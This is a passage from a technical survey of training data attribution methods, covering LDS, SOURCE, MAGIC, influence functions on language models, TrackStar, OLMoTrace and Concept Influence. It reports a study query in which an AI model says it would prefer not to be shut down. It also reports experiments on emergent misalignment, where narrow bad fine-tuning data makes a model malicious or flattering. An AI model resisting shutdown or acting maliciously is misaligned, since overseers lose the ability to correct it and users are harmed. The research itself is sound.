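Researchers usually test such sums with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues used for TRAK. The LDS is the rank correlation between the summed scores of random training subsets and the outputs of networks trained on those subsets. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, use 100 subsets. For each subset, they average the outputs of 5 to 100 networks with different seeds. They then average the correlation over many queries.

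An LDS of 1 means the scores put the subsets in exactly the right order, and random scores would get 0. The measure is much more practical than leave-one-out retraining, because removing half the data, or even 1% of it, usually changes the output far more than removing one example does.

Like the correlations in leave-one-out tests, it also doesn't measure whether the absolute size of the scores is right. The standard version compares only average outputs. When Mlodozeniec and colleagues replaced the average with the variance, every method except unrolled differentiation did badly.

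Random subsets also rarely test the removal of a whole group of similar examples. If a training set contains ten photographs of the same person, a random half leaves out all ten only about once in a thousand draws, so a high LDS is weak evidence about what would happen if someone deleted that person's photographs. It therefore helps to test targeted removal as well. Bae, Lin and colleagues also removed the examples that each method ranked as most supportive of a correct prediction, and counted how often the retrained network got the query wrong.

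### Following an example through the training run

Influence functions use only the final parameters. Unrolled differentiation calculates how changing one example's weight would alter every later step of the same run.

In the run that trained the line on (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6) once each, in that order, with a step size of 0.1 and a starting slope of 0, the step for (1, 1) raised the slope by 0.1. Each later step multiplied this difference by 1 − 0.1x², which is 0.6 for (2, 2) and 0.1 for (3, 6). The final slope was therefore only 0.006 higher than it would have been without (1, 1). The ideal form of TracIn attributes a 0.38 drop in the loss on the query (2, 2) to (1, 1), because it leaves out how later steps change the effect of the first. Skipping the step for (1, 1) would actually have made the final loss on the query 0.02 lower.

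The calculation can also run backwards from the query's gradient at the end of training, which gives the effect of every training example in one pass. But it needs the parameters from every step, and saving them all is impractical for a large model.

SOURCE, the method that Bae and colleagues proposed in 2024, needs only a few checkpoints. It divides training into segments and treats the average gradient and Hessian as constant within each one. For a segment of K steps of size η, an example's effect in a direction with curvature σ is proportional to

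(1 − e^(−ηKσ)) / σ,

and every later segment multiplies this effect by its own e^(−ηKσ). With 100 steps of size 0.1, a segment erases earlier effects almost completely where the curvature is 10, but keeps 90% of them where it is 0.01. If there is only one segment, the formula behaves much like an influence function with a damping of 1/(ηK). This is also the damping that LiSSA adds when it stops early.

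SOURCE accounts for the length of training, so it does not assume that the network has reached a minimum. With checkpoints from a single run, it had a higher LDS than influence functions, TRAK and TracIn on regression, image and text tasks. It also did well on networks trained for only three passes through the data, and on networks trained on one data set and then another. When each method could average over ten networks, SOURCE still came first on every task except CIFAR-10. But all the methods did much worse at predicting the effect of removing a single example. With the six checkpoints that Bae and colleagues used, SOURCE takes about six times as much computation as influence functions with the same approximate Hessian.

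### Exact derivatives for one particular model

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, remove the randomness from training by fixing the seed and the order of the data. They then ask how this particular network would have turned out with different training data. The same data always produce the same network, so training adds no random variation that would make the network harder to predict. Their question is also closer to what a patient wants to know about the model a hospital uses.

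MAGIC calculates the exact derivative of the query's loss with respect to the weight of every training example by working backwards through the whole training run. It uses REPLAY, an algorithm from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) that saves only a few checkpoints. When the calculation needs the parameters from another step, REPLAY reruns training from the nearest earlier checkpoint, as explained in *GUILD* (2026), a paper on collecting robot training data.

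Ilyas and Engstrom removed random samples of 1% of the training data and retrained with the same seed. On CIFAR-10, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. On Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned to follow instructions, MAGIC reached 0.97, while TRAK and influence functions with an approximate Hessian did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes correctly, while the other methods were wrong by orders of magnitude.

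The comparison favours MAGIC somewhat, because part of a network's response to its training data may be specific to its random seed, and Park and colleagues designed TRAK to predict the average over many seeds. Averaging MAGIC's predictions over several seeds would also predict that average, but would multiply the computation required.

Each MAGIC query takes three to five times as much computation as training the network. One CIFAR-10 query takes about 15 minutes on one graphics processor, and TRAK and influence functions take 20 to 100 times as long. But their running time hardly increases with more queries, while MAGIC has to be rerun for each one. At 15 minutes each, all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take 2,500 hours.

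MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles the change in the output. Many standard training procedures are not smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom cite a mathematical result that no method that adds up individual scores can predict such training well. Researchers can often modify the procedure to make it smooth. They can also train for a few hundred steps first, but the data from those steps then receive no scores.

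### Long runs, other seeds and whole families of data

*MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) tested MAGIC on small language models that learn arithmetic from scratch, trained half on web data and half on artificial arithmetic texts. For a model with 86 million parameters, the researchers tried to compute the derivative back through all 30,518 training steps. It grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Even at 0.4%, it would grow by a factor of about 10⁵³ over all the steps, and 45% of the scores became too large for the computer to represent.

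Limiting the size of the derivative during the calculation made all the scores finite, but their LDS was only 0.22 in one run and 0.17 in another. Each LDS was computed from just 12 retrained subsets, so the true correlation could be zero or fairly strong, and it remains unclear whether the scores are useful.

Short stretches of training gave much better results. Lee and colleagues examined four windows of 100 steps in the training of a model with 152 million parameters. The first window came before the model could solve any of the 200 test problems, and the last came when it could solve most of them. With 48 subsets per window, the median LDS was between 0.86 and 0.99. Simple dot products of gradients, which ignore the steps in between, had an LDS near zero.

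Even scores that were accurate for one training run did not carry over to others. Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimisers, and the correlations between the resulting rankings were at most 0.09. A developer who deletes the most harmful blocks and then retrains with a new seed may therefore gain nothing from the ranking.

Broader patterns did carry over. Blocks of worked arithmetic examples were more than twice as common in the most helpful 5% as in the data as a whole, and equally common in the most harmful 5%. When Lee and colleagues deleted all of these blocks and trained for eight passes through the remaining data, the model solved none of the 200 test problems. It solved 148 when they deleted the same number of random blocks instead. Adding up the scores would have suggested that worked examples hardly matter as a group,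 because their average score was close to zero.

This is not a strict test of additivity, because the scores covered 100 steps and the deletion affected a much longer run. The worked examples also had the same format as the test problems, so the model may have failed partly because it had never learned the format. Still, adding up the scores would have given a badly wrong prediction of the deletion's effect.

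### Fewer passes for many queries

Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, try to reduce the computation MAGIC needs for many queries. The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, so one backward pass can start from a mixture of queries and return the same mixture of their scores. The method runs backward passes with different mixtures, then approximates each query's scores with the closest combination of the results. To find that combination, it also runs a forward pass through training after each backward pass. The approximation works best when many queries depend on the training data in similar ways.

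They propose two rules for choosing the mixtures. MAGE is designed to reproduce the scores themselves, and SPELL is designed to achieve a high LDS. The table shows their results for 500 CIFAR-10 queries, with error measured relative to the size of MAGIC's exact scores. In the first row, each pass handles one query, without mixtures.

| Method | Backward passes | Error in scores | LDS, 1% removed | LDS, 5% removed |
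|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single queries | 100 | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| MAGE | 100 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| MAGIC | 500 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

MAGE reproduces the scores far more accurately than SPELL but has a lower LDS. Queries with very large scores dominate the total error, while the LDS gives every query the same weight. Someone looking for the training data with the largest effects overall might prefer MAGE, and someone who wants to explain each prediction separately would be better off with SPELL.

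SPELL uses a fifth as many passes as MAGIC but achieves only half its LDS. Its LDS of 0.34 with 50 passes is not far above the 0.25 that existing methods reached in Ilyas and Engstrom's similar experiment. Chen and colleagues did not include TRAK or influence functions in their comparison.

The last row also shows the limits of adding up scores. MAGIC's scores are exact for small changes in weight, but they predicted the effect of removing 5% of the images less well than the effect of removing 1%. The predictions did not get worse in this way for a language model that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned on short stories, where the LDS was above 0.99 in both cases.

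### When no single example makes a difference

Zheng Dai and David Gifford of MIT found a way to remove training examples exactly, without retraining. They studied diffusion models, which generate images by gradually turning random noise into a picture. According to MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), they built each generator as an ensemble of many small networks, each trained on a different part of the data. To find out what an ensemble would have produced without a certain photograph, they switch off every network trained on it and generate the image again.

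For each generated image, Dai and Gifford looked for the removal of training data that changed the image the most. They called the size of that change the counterfactual radius. They trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and more than 160,000 images and found that the radius shrank as the data grew. It followed an inverse power law, so each tenfold increase in the data reduces the radius by the same factor. They call this attribution decay. With large data sets, they could often remove any single image, or all the works of any one artist, with almost no effect on the generated image.

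An ensemble might exaggerate this decay, because switching off a few of its many parts may not change much. Dai and Gifford therefore also trained 1,282 separate models at a small scale, and the decay appeared there too. It persisted when they kept the removed fraction of the data constant and when they measured similarity in other ways. The ensembles' images were about as good as those from 24 conventional models, although the ensembles did poorly with little data.

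The evidence for decay up to 160,000 images is therefore good. Commercial generators train on billions of images, so applying the result to them is an extrapolation. Whether language models behave the same way is an open question, according to MIT's account. Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) reported that most images from generators with large training sets cannot be traced to their training data. Kaptur's *Can AI images be traced back to their sources*, a commentary for people who license images, argues that the finding is narrower than the news coverage suggested.

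Dai argues that if an output stays the same without a piece of data, that piece did not affect it. If this is true of every piece in turn, it makes little sense to attribute the output to any one of them. The argument is convincing if "attribute" means that the output depended on that one piece, but it does not show that the output did not depend on the training data as a whole.

An image generator could still produce a portrait if any one image were removed from its training set, but not if all of them were. The images share responsibility for the portrait, much as 60 committee members share responsibility for a motion that passes by 60 votes to 40, even though it would have passed without any one of them. A payment scheme could reflect this by dividing the credit among the images, as Data Shapley does.

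Removing a work may also have no effect because traces of it remain elsewhere in the data. Yavuz (2026), in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, considers removing all of David Hockney's paintings from a training set. Dai calls such scenarios speculative, but accepts that a generator might still produce something like *A Bigger Splash* if the data contained traces of it, such as parodies or photographs with the painting in the background. The resemblance would then still come from Hockney, even though removing his paintings had changed nothing. A fairer test would remove the traces as well, but finding them all would be very difficult.

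In copyright, a work's effect on a particular output matters if the wrong lies only in the output, but not if copying works into a training set without permission is itself wrong. In the first case, training on more works without permission makes each one harder to connect to the result. Dai finds it ironic that "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is."

Gifford thinks companies should adopt designs like the ensemble if they want to show that their images do not derive from individual works. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, concludes instead that courts will have to assess copying without relying on attribution. Reliable attribution would show whether a resemblance is due to copying or coincidence, but he expects attribution to fail for the models that matter.

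## Do influence functions find the relevant text in a language model's training data?

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. Its training data may contain trillions of tokens. Researchers compute influence scores for the training texts, or for a sample of them, and check whether the highest-scoring texts are relevant. A text can be relevant because it states the same thing as the model's output, or because training on it makes that output more likely. Texts are often relevant in only one of these ways.

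### Making the calculation small enough

Computing influence scores requires the gradient of every training text and the product of the inverse Hessian and the query's gradient. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) approximated the inverse Hessian with EK-FAC. This method refines K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which Martens and Grosse published in 2015 to speed up training.

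A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its part of the Hessian has 16 trillion entries. K-FAC replaces them with 17 million numbers.

1. It uses the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which has no negative curvature.
2. It treats the layers as independent and ignores any curvature that involves weights from two layers.
3. The gradient for a weight is the value of its input multiplied by the rate at which the loss changes with its output. K-FAC assumes that these two factors are statistically independent. It then needs only a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix A of average products between inputs and a 4,000 × 4,000 matrix S of average products between output rates.
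4. It inverts both matrices and computes S⁻¹VA⁻¹, where V is the layer's part of the query's gradient, arranged in 4,000 rows and 1,000 columns.

K-FAC assumes that a layer's inputs are independent of the gradients at its output, which can be wrong. Suppose a layer has a single weight and processes two equally common tokens. The squared input is 1 for the first token and 4 for the second, while the squared output gradient is 4 for the first and 1 for the second. The weight's squared gradient is the product of the two, which is 4 for both tokens, so the curvature is 4. K-FAC multiplies the averages, 2.5 and 2.5, and gets 6.25. EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, keeps K-FAC's principal directions but measures the curvature along each one from whole gradients, which gives 4. In a larger layer, the directions may still be inaccurate.

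K-FAC and EK-FAC compute these matrices only once per model. Each new query then takes a few matrix multiplications, while LiSSA has to start again for every query. In tests on small networks and an 810-million-parameter language model, Grosse and colleagues found that EK-FAC matched the proximal Bregman response function about as well as LiSSA did, and better than plain gradient products did. They did not compare the scores with the results of retraining.

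Computing all the training gradients is then the main obstacle, because it takes about as much work as training the model. Grosse and colleagues tried two shortcuts. One was to score only the 10,000 texts that shared the most distinctive words with the query, but this excludes texts related in meaning but not in wording. The other was to compress the gradients of dozens of queries and hold them all in memory, so one pass through the training texts served every query.

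In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) compress the training gradients as well, so they can store and reuse them for later queries. Their method, TrackStar, treats training texts and queries in the same way.

1. It divides each entry of a text's gradient by that entry's typical size, which the training software has already estimated. This stops a few parameters with large gradients from dominating.
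2. It uses random matrices, much as TRAK does, to shorten the gradient from billions of entries to 65,536.
3. It corrects for curvature with a matrix of average products between the compressed gradients. Some of these gradients come from the queries, which reduces the weight of anything the queries have in common, such as the wording of the question.
4. It scales the result to length 1, so the score is the cosine of the two vectors.

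Even after compression, the gradients of 365 million passages took up 87 terabytes.

Chang and colleagues searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences for ones that state a given fact. Without any of the corrections, the top ten included such a sentence for 11% of the facts, and scaling alone raised this to 36%. Long texts tend to have large gradients, so without scaling they rank above the others. But the scaled score no longer estimates how much the query's loss would change if the model hadn't been trained on the text. A short text with a tiny effect can outrank a long one with a large effect if its gradient is closer to the direction of the query's gradient.

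### From shared words to shared themes

Grosse and colleagues computed influence scores for four language models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. The largest network in earlier work on influence functions had 300 million. For most experiments, Grosse and colleagues searched at least 10 million passages, only a fraction of the training data, and included only the feed-forward layers, which contain most of the parameters.

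In one query, a person asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and it replies that it would prefer to keep existing and learning. For the smallest model, the most influential passages only shared phrases with the reply. One was about a coalition government that had "no right to continue existing". For the largest model, the most influential passages included a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer learns that its crew must leave, and a story about a man dying of thirst in a desert.

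A word problem about a girl who sells clips to her friends gave a similar result. The smallest model's top passages included a legal text about the clips on a lift, while the largest model's included a calculation of the average number of friends in a group. For simple factual queries, however, even the smallest model's top passages often contained the answer.

In larger models, text in one language also had more influence on queries in another. Grosse and colleagues took the ten most influential English passages for two queries and translated the queries into Korean and Turkish. The passages had almost no influence on the translated queries in the smallest model, but their influence grew with model size.

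These results depend largely on readers seeing a connection in the passages, and a theme as broad as the wish to survive is easy to find. Grosse and colleagues also set aside passages whose influence came almost entirely from a few tokens. These passages often looked irrelevant, but it is unclear whether they were errors or real influences. A stronger test used six famous quotations that the model could complete. The top passages always contained the quotation, so the scores can find an exact source when there is one.

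Another experiment used invented facts, such as "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff." Grosse and colleagues wrote training sentences about him and computed their influence on the model's completing that sentence with his name. Sentences that gave the office before the name scored highly, even when reworded. Sentences that gave the name first scored much lower, no higher than sentences that mentioned the name without the office. This difference may reflect a real limit on what the model learns from a sentence, but the scores estimate only the effects of small changes to the finished model, so a full training run could still teach it the fact in both directions.

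No single passage dominated the results. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Reading the top ten passages therefore shows only a small part of what made the output likely. Grosse and colleagues take the results of the shutdown query as weak evidence that the assistant was imitating its training data rather than planning to survive, but they accept that an ability to plan could come from so many texts that none stands out.

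### Facts and procedures

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked whether a model uses its training data differently when it calculates than when it recalls a fact. They used EK-FAC to score the influence of 5 million training passages on two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They gave each model 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 reasoning questions, which required doing two-step arithmetic, finding the slope of a line through two points, or solving simple equations.

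For the smaller model, the 500 most influential passages contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the reasoning questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and 0%. The larger model's factual questions were more obscure, which probably explains part of the drop from 55% to 30%.

The top passages for reasoning questions often showed how to do the calculation. A formula or code for finding a slope appeared in the top 100 passages for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model, and for all 20 in the larger one. Passages that influenced the answer to one slope question tended to influence the answers to the others, whereas most factual questions depended on different passages. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models learn procedures from many texts and do not simply look up answers.

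The evidence for procedures is fairly strong, because control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but required no reasoning mostly did not share influential passages in this way. The missing answers are weaker evidence, because a passage can reach the top 500 only if it is among the 5 million sampled. Ruis and colleagues searched part of the sample for answers outside the top 500. They found answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but a full answer for only one, and they expect their keyword search missed some.

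More influential texts may also lie outside the sample. Ruis and colleagues think it unlikely that a model would need rare texts to subtract and multiply small numbers. That is plausible for arithmetic but less obvious for equations.

### Text that states a fact and text that changes the answer

Chang and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on C4, a collection of web pages with 160 billion tokens. They avoided the sampling problem by searching all 365 million passages for each of 5,415 facts. They compared TrackStar with BM25, which ranks passages by the words they share with the query, without using the model, and with Gecko, a separate network that compares the meanings of texts.

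The first two measures in the table show how well each method finds passages that state the fact. The reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position of the first such passage on the list, so it is ½ if that passage is second. For the last measure, Chang and colleagues trained the finished model for one more step on each of the top ten passages separately and averaged the rise in the probability of the correct answer.

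| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Fact stated in top ten | Rise in answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.636 | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| Gradient dot product | 0.003 | 1.5% | 0.04% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.252 | 39.3% | 1.95% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11% |

BM25 was much better than TrackStar at finding text that states a fact, but much worse at finding text that changes the model's answer. In the experiment with Wikipedia sentences, training on sentences known to state the fact raised the answer's probability by 0.52%, while training on TrackStar's choices raised it by 0.90%. TrackStar's lower rank at finding stated facts therefore doesn't simply mean that it missed the text that most affects the answer.

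Many of the other passages TrackStar chose could help a model make a good guess. For the statement that the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany, the top passage was a record listing for an orchestra from Amsterdam. For the statement that a man called Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about an American professor whose first name is Alemayehu. A model that has learned which country a name usually comes from can often guess where a person with that name died. Some results were noise, such as a podcast about video games and comics for the statement that Cadillac was formed in Detroit.

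Each kind of method had an advantage in one of the tests. A passage that states a fact about Carleton College will nearly always contain the words "Carleton College", which favors BM25. The test with one more training step favors TrackStar, which relies on gradient products, but this test does not show which passages originally taught the model the fact. If the model learned a common fact early, the passages that taught it may have small gradients by the end of training and so have little effect in this test.

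The texts TrackStar selected stated the fact more often as the models grew larger and trained for longer. Chang and colleagues infer that more capable models rely more on texts that state the facts. If so, the texts that influence a model and the texts that state the fact may overlap more in current models, but the largest model tested had 8 billion parameters.

### A test with a known source

The researchers in these experiments did not know beforehand which texts had taught the model what it knew. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, November 2026) used a three-step setup in which those texts were known in advance.

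1. They chose a property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, and filtered the sentences that contain it out of the training data.
2. They trained one model on all the data and another on what was left after filtering. They kept only the queries that the first model got right and the second got wrong, since the first must have needed the filtered sentences for these.
3. They computed influence scores for the first model and counted how many of the top ten training sentences contained the property.

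They trained models with the GPT-2 architecture, which OpenAI released in 2019, on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens from Common Corpus, a collection of freely licensed texts. To test facts, they also used a model trained on Wikipedia. For each grammatical construction, the models had to give a correct sentence a higher probability than an incorrect one, so guessing would be right half the time. A fact counted as learned only if the model ranked the right answer first under three different phrasings.

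The accuracy figures below are for the largest Common Corpus model and the Wikipedia model. Precision is the share of the best influence method's top ten sentences that contain the property.

| Property | Correct and incorrect sentence | Accuracy, all data | Accuracy, filtered data | Precision | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There" sentences | There are few cars / There are all cars | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% | lower |
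| Words that need a negation | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86.0% | 54.0% | up to 51% | lower |
| Order of words in questions | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 58.7% | 44.5% | up to 51% | about equal |
| Reflexives | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, Common Corpus | – | 18.8% | 15.1% | 35% | lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | – | 20.5% | 17.3% | 26% | lower |

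The 86% figure is less impressive than it looks because fewer than 90 of the 1,000 sentence pairs passed the second step. Few passed because the model could judge most of the "there" sentences correctly even without the filtered text, perhaps because the filter missed some examples. The model also got surprisingly many facts right without the text. It got only 52 facts from Common Corpus and 261 from Wikipedia right with the text and wrong without it.

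BM25's results depend heavily on how Sindlinger and colleagues ranked the training sentences. They subtracted each sentence's score for the incorrect query from its score for the correct one. For reflexives, this cancels every word except "himself" and "herself", which presumably explains BM25's perfect result, since any sentence with "himself" counts as relevant. For facts, the subtraction hurts BM25 because it cancels words that matter. With "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", only "France" and "Germany" still affect the ranking, and "Paris" does not. BM25 did substantially better when they ranked sentences by the correct query alone, so its low result does not contradict that of Chang and colleagues.

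People who want to explain an ordinary output usually have no incorrect version to subtract. The influence methods gave fairly similar rankings without one for facts, "there" sentences and questions, but the correct sentence alone was not enough for reflexives and words that need a negation.

Sindlinger and colleagues compared three influence methods, all with compressed and scaled gradients. K-FAC was the best on all four grammatical properties, and TrackStar was slightly better on facts. The plain cosine of gradients, which amounts to a scaled version of TracIn that uses only the final checkpoint, was the weakest. Curvature therefore seems worth including, but EK-FAC's extra correction improved average precision by only about 0.2 percentage points over K-FAC.

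Most of the retrieved sentences that lacked a grammatical property were still related to it. A sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" could support "The boy hurt himself", because "his" and "himself" both agree with "boy". For words that need a negation, some of the retrieved sentences had a negation but no such word. These links are plausible, but the researchers chose the categories after looking at the results, and negations are common enough that some would be retrieved by chance.

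For facts in the Wikipedia model, 19% of K-FAC's top ten sentences contained both names and 66% contained only one. Fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." made up 22% of the top ten. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these fragments to the scaling step, because a single name dominates the gradient of such a short text.

The models are tiny by current standards and all have the same architecture. Sindlinger and colleagues used only one seed, even though influence scores can change a lot between training runs. They searched a sample of 5 million sentences and, for facts, also the filtered ones. They did not test variants such as Concept Influence, which replaces the query's loss with a measure of a concept inside the model.

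### Removing the indirect evidence

Retraining can test whether related sentences teach a model grammar. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026, *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*) ran this test for 15 grammatical phenomena in English. They trained five 67-million-parameter models on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia and ranked the sentences by scaled EK-FAC scores.

For each phenomenon, they used hand-written filters to set aside the sentences that contain it, then selected the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the data. One phenomenon is the choice of "themselves" in "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves", where the pronoun must agree with "adults" rather than the nearer noun, "Victoria". The filter matches sentences whose subject contains a clause like "who left Victoria". One influential sentence that it did not match was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray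 themselves."

Dai and colleagues removed these 60,000 sentences and retrained each model from the same starting parameters, with the data in the same order. For comparison, they instead removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the random ones for all 15 phenomena in all five models. Averaged over the models, the extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the 60,000 sentences that BM25 ranked highest lowered accuracy less than removing the influential ones.

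The sentences were also fairly specific to each phenomenon. Removing those for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points and on the others by 0.3.

This is better evidence than a plausible list of sentences because the models were retrained from scratch and tested on sentences that played no part in the ranking. It is compatible with the poor results for removing single examples, since 60,000 sentences have a much larger effect than one, and a ranking can identify an influential group without ordering its members correctly. The experiment does not show that the scores predict the size of the loss. Each model had its own ranking, so it is unknown whether a ranking from one model would work for another with a different seed.

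For five phenomena, removing 60,000 influential sentences without the construction did more harm than removing 60,000 sentences with it. The comparison is uneven because Dai and colleagues chose the sentences with the construction at random, not by influence. Sentences with the construction were more common near the top of the influence ranking than in the data as a whole, but they made up at most 34.1% of the top 60,000 for any phenomenon.

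The filters may have missed some sentences with the construction, and Dai and colleagues did not check by hand how many. Accuracy also tended to fall most on the phenomena where the models had been least accurate to begin with. The test sentences come from templates, so for these phenomena the influential text may have taught the models little more than a preference for certain templates. Even at this small scale, the experiment took 270 training runs and about 5,700 hours of GPU time, which shows why nobody does the same for large models.

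### Finding the exact words

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a public tool that shows, without using gradients, which parts of a language model's response appear word for word in its training data. The tool works with OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data are public. The largest model's training data contain 4.6 trillion tokens, and a search takes about 4.5 seconds on average.

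OLMoTrace is fast because it searches an index, built in advance, that lists every position in the training data in alphabetical order of the text that follows it. To find the longest match for the text starting at a given word of the response, the tool looks up where that text would belong in the index. The longest match must be next to that place, because entries that begin with the same text are grouped together, as in a dictionary. The tool then keeps the matches that are long and contain unusual words, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents with BM25.

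OLMoTrace is useful for checking a claim. When the model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, OLMoTrace found the same words in its training data, and a user could open the source and judge how reliable it was. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as causes of the response, or even as evidence for it. The matches depend only on the words of the response and the training data, so they would be the same if a person had written the response.

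Failing to find a match does not rule out a source either. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with changed variable and function names. OLMoTrace did well on seven-token snippets, which seldom include a changed name. For longer snippets, it found only short matches that many documents share, and it no longer ranked the true source first.

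## Do the scores help to find faulty data and the sources of unwanted behaviour?

Developers can correct wrong labels and delete harmful documents once they find them. Influence scores are worth computing for this purpose if they lead to a better model than a method that needs less compute, given the same number of corrections. Such methods include ranking examples by training loss, comparing latent representations and asking a language model to read the data.

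### Wrong labels

Someone who checks labels often has no particular query in mind. Koh and Liang therefore use each training example as its own query. The result is the example's self-influence,

(1/n) ∇L(z, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂),

which estimates how much the loss on z would rise if the model had not been trained on z. A high value means that the rest of the data point to a different answer, as they often do when a label is wrong.

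Training loss is the obvious alternative because training already computes it, but an example with high leverage lowers its own loss by pulling the model towards itself. In the three-point data set, suppose the 6 in (3, 6) is a typing error for 3.

| Example | Training loss | Leverage | Self-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.207 | 1/14 | 0.030 |
| (2, 2) | 0.827 | 4/14 | 0.472 |
| (3, 6) | 0.574 | 9/14 | 0.738 |

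The example with the highest loss is (2, 2), which is correct, whereas self-influence ranks the faulty example first. When the loss is half the squared error, self-influence equals the loss times twice the leverage, so the two rankings differ only if some examples have much more leverage than others.

Koh and Liang tested this with a logistic regression that recognises spam from the words in each email. They flipped a random 10% of the labels on its 4,147 training emails, then simulated a person who checks emails in a given order and corrects every wrong label. Checking a random fifth of the emails finds about a fifth of the errors. Checking in order of self-influence found the flipped labels faster than checking in order of training loss or at random, and accuracy on 1,035 test emails also recovered faster. The result held over 40 repetitions with different flipped labels.

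This is good evidence for logistic regression, but random flips are probably the easiest errors to find. If one person marks every newsletter as spam, removing one of them from the training data hardly changes the model's loss on it, because the others have the same wrong label. Its self-influence is therefore low, and so is its training loss.

A further problem is that large networks can fit even wrong labels almost perfectly, which leaves tiny gradients at the end of training. The planted images in Tailor and colleagues' experiment had wrong labels, and influence functions missed nearly all of them, while comparing latent representations found nearly all. That test started from known errors and did not use self-influence, so it does not directly repeat the spam test. But it suggests that the advantage of influence functions over simple methods may not carry over from logistic regression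 to networks.

### From a single answer to a trait

Developers of language models also want to find the data behind general tendencies, such as flattery or malice. No single query captures a tendency, and an influence score for one answer also reflects that answer's incidental wording. Coalson, Bae and colleagues found standard influence functions ineffective at discovering harmful training records. Their method for reducing toxic language, IF-Guide, scores individual tokens instead.

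Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, keep whole examples but change what the score measures. They represent a trait as a direction v in the latent space of one of the model's layers. One source of such directions is a probe, a simple linear classifier that learns to separate texts with the trait from texts without it. Another is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks latent representations down into features, many of which people can label. If a(q) is the latent representation of a query, v · a(q) measures how strongly the trait is present. Removing a training example z changes this quantity by approximately

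(1/n) ∇(v · a(q))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂),

so a negative value means that z strengthens the trait. The only change from an ordinary influence score is that the gradient of v · a(q) replaces the gradient of the query's loss. Kowal and colleagues approximate the inverse Hessian with EK-FAC.

Their main tests concern emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B on four data sets: misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. Half of each data set was harmless. They ranked the examples, retrained the models either without the highest-scoring examples or on those examples alone, and had another language model rate the answers from 0 to 100 for malice or flattery.

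Concept Influence did better than standard influence functions on all four data sets and for both traits. A small part of the data caused much of the harm. Training on all the insecure-code data gave a malice score near 1, while training on only the highest-scoring part gave a score about ten times as high.

Part of the gain may come from a better description of the target, because the direction and the ratings both concern malice in general, while a standard influence score concerns particular answers. Two methods that need less compute use the same direction without gradients or a Hessian, so they help to separate the effect of the better description from that of the influence calculation.

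- The Vector Filter runs the model on a training example and computes v · a for the recorded answer.
- Projection Difference also has the model write its own answer to the same prompt, and subtracts v · a for that answer.

Suppose the recorded answer to one prompt measures 3 along the "malice" direction and the model's own answer measures 2.8. For another prompt the figures are 2 and −1. The Vector Filter uses only the recorded answers, so it ranks the first example higher, with 3 against 2. Projection Difference subtracts the figure for the model's own answer, so it ranks the second higher, with 3 against 0.2. The model's own answer to the first prompt is already similar to the recorded one, so training on that example would change the model little.

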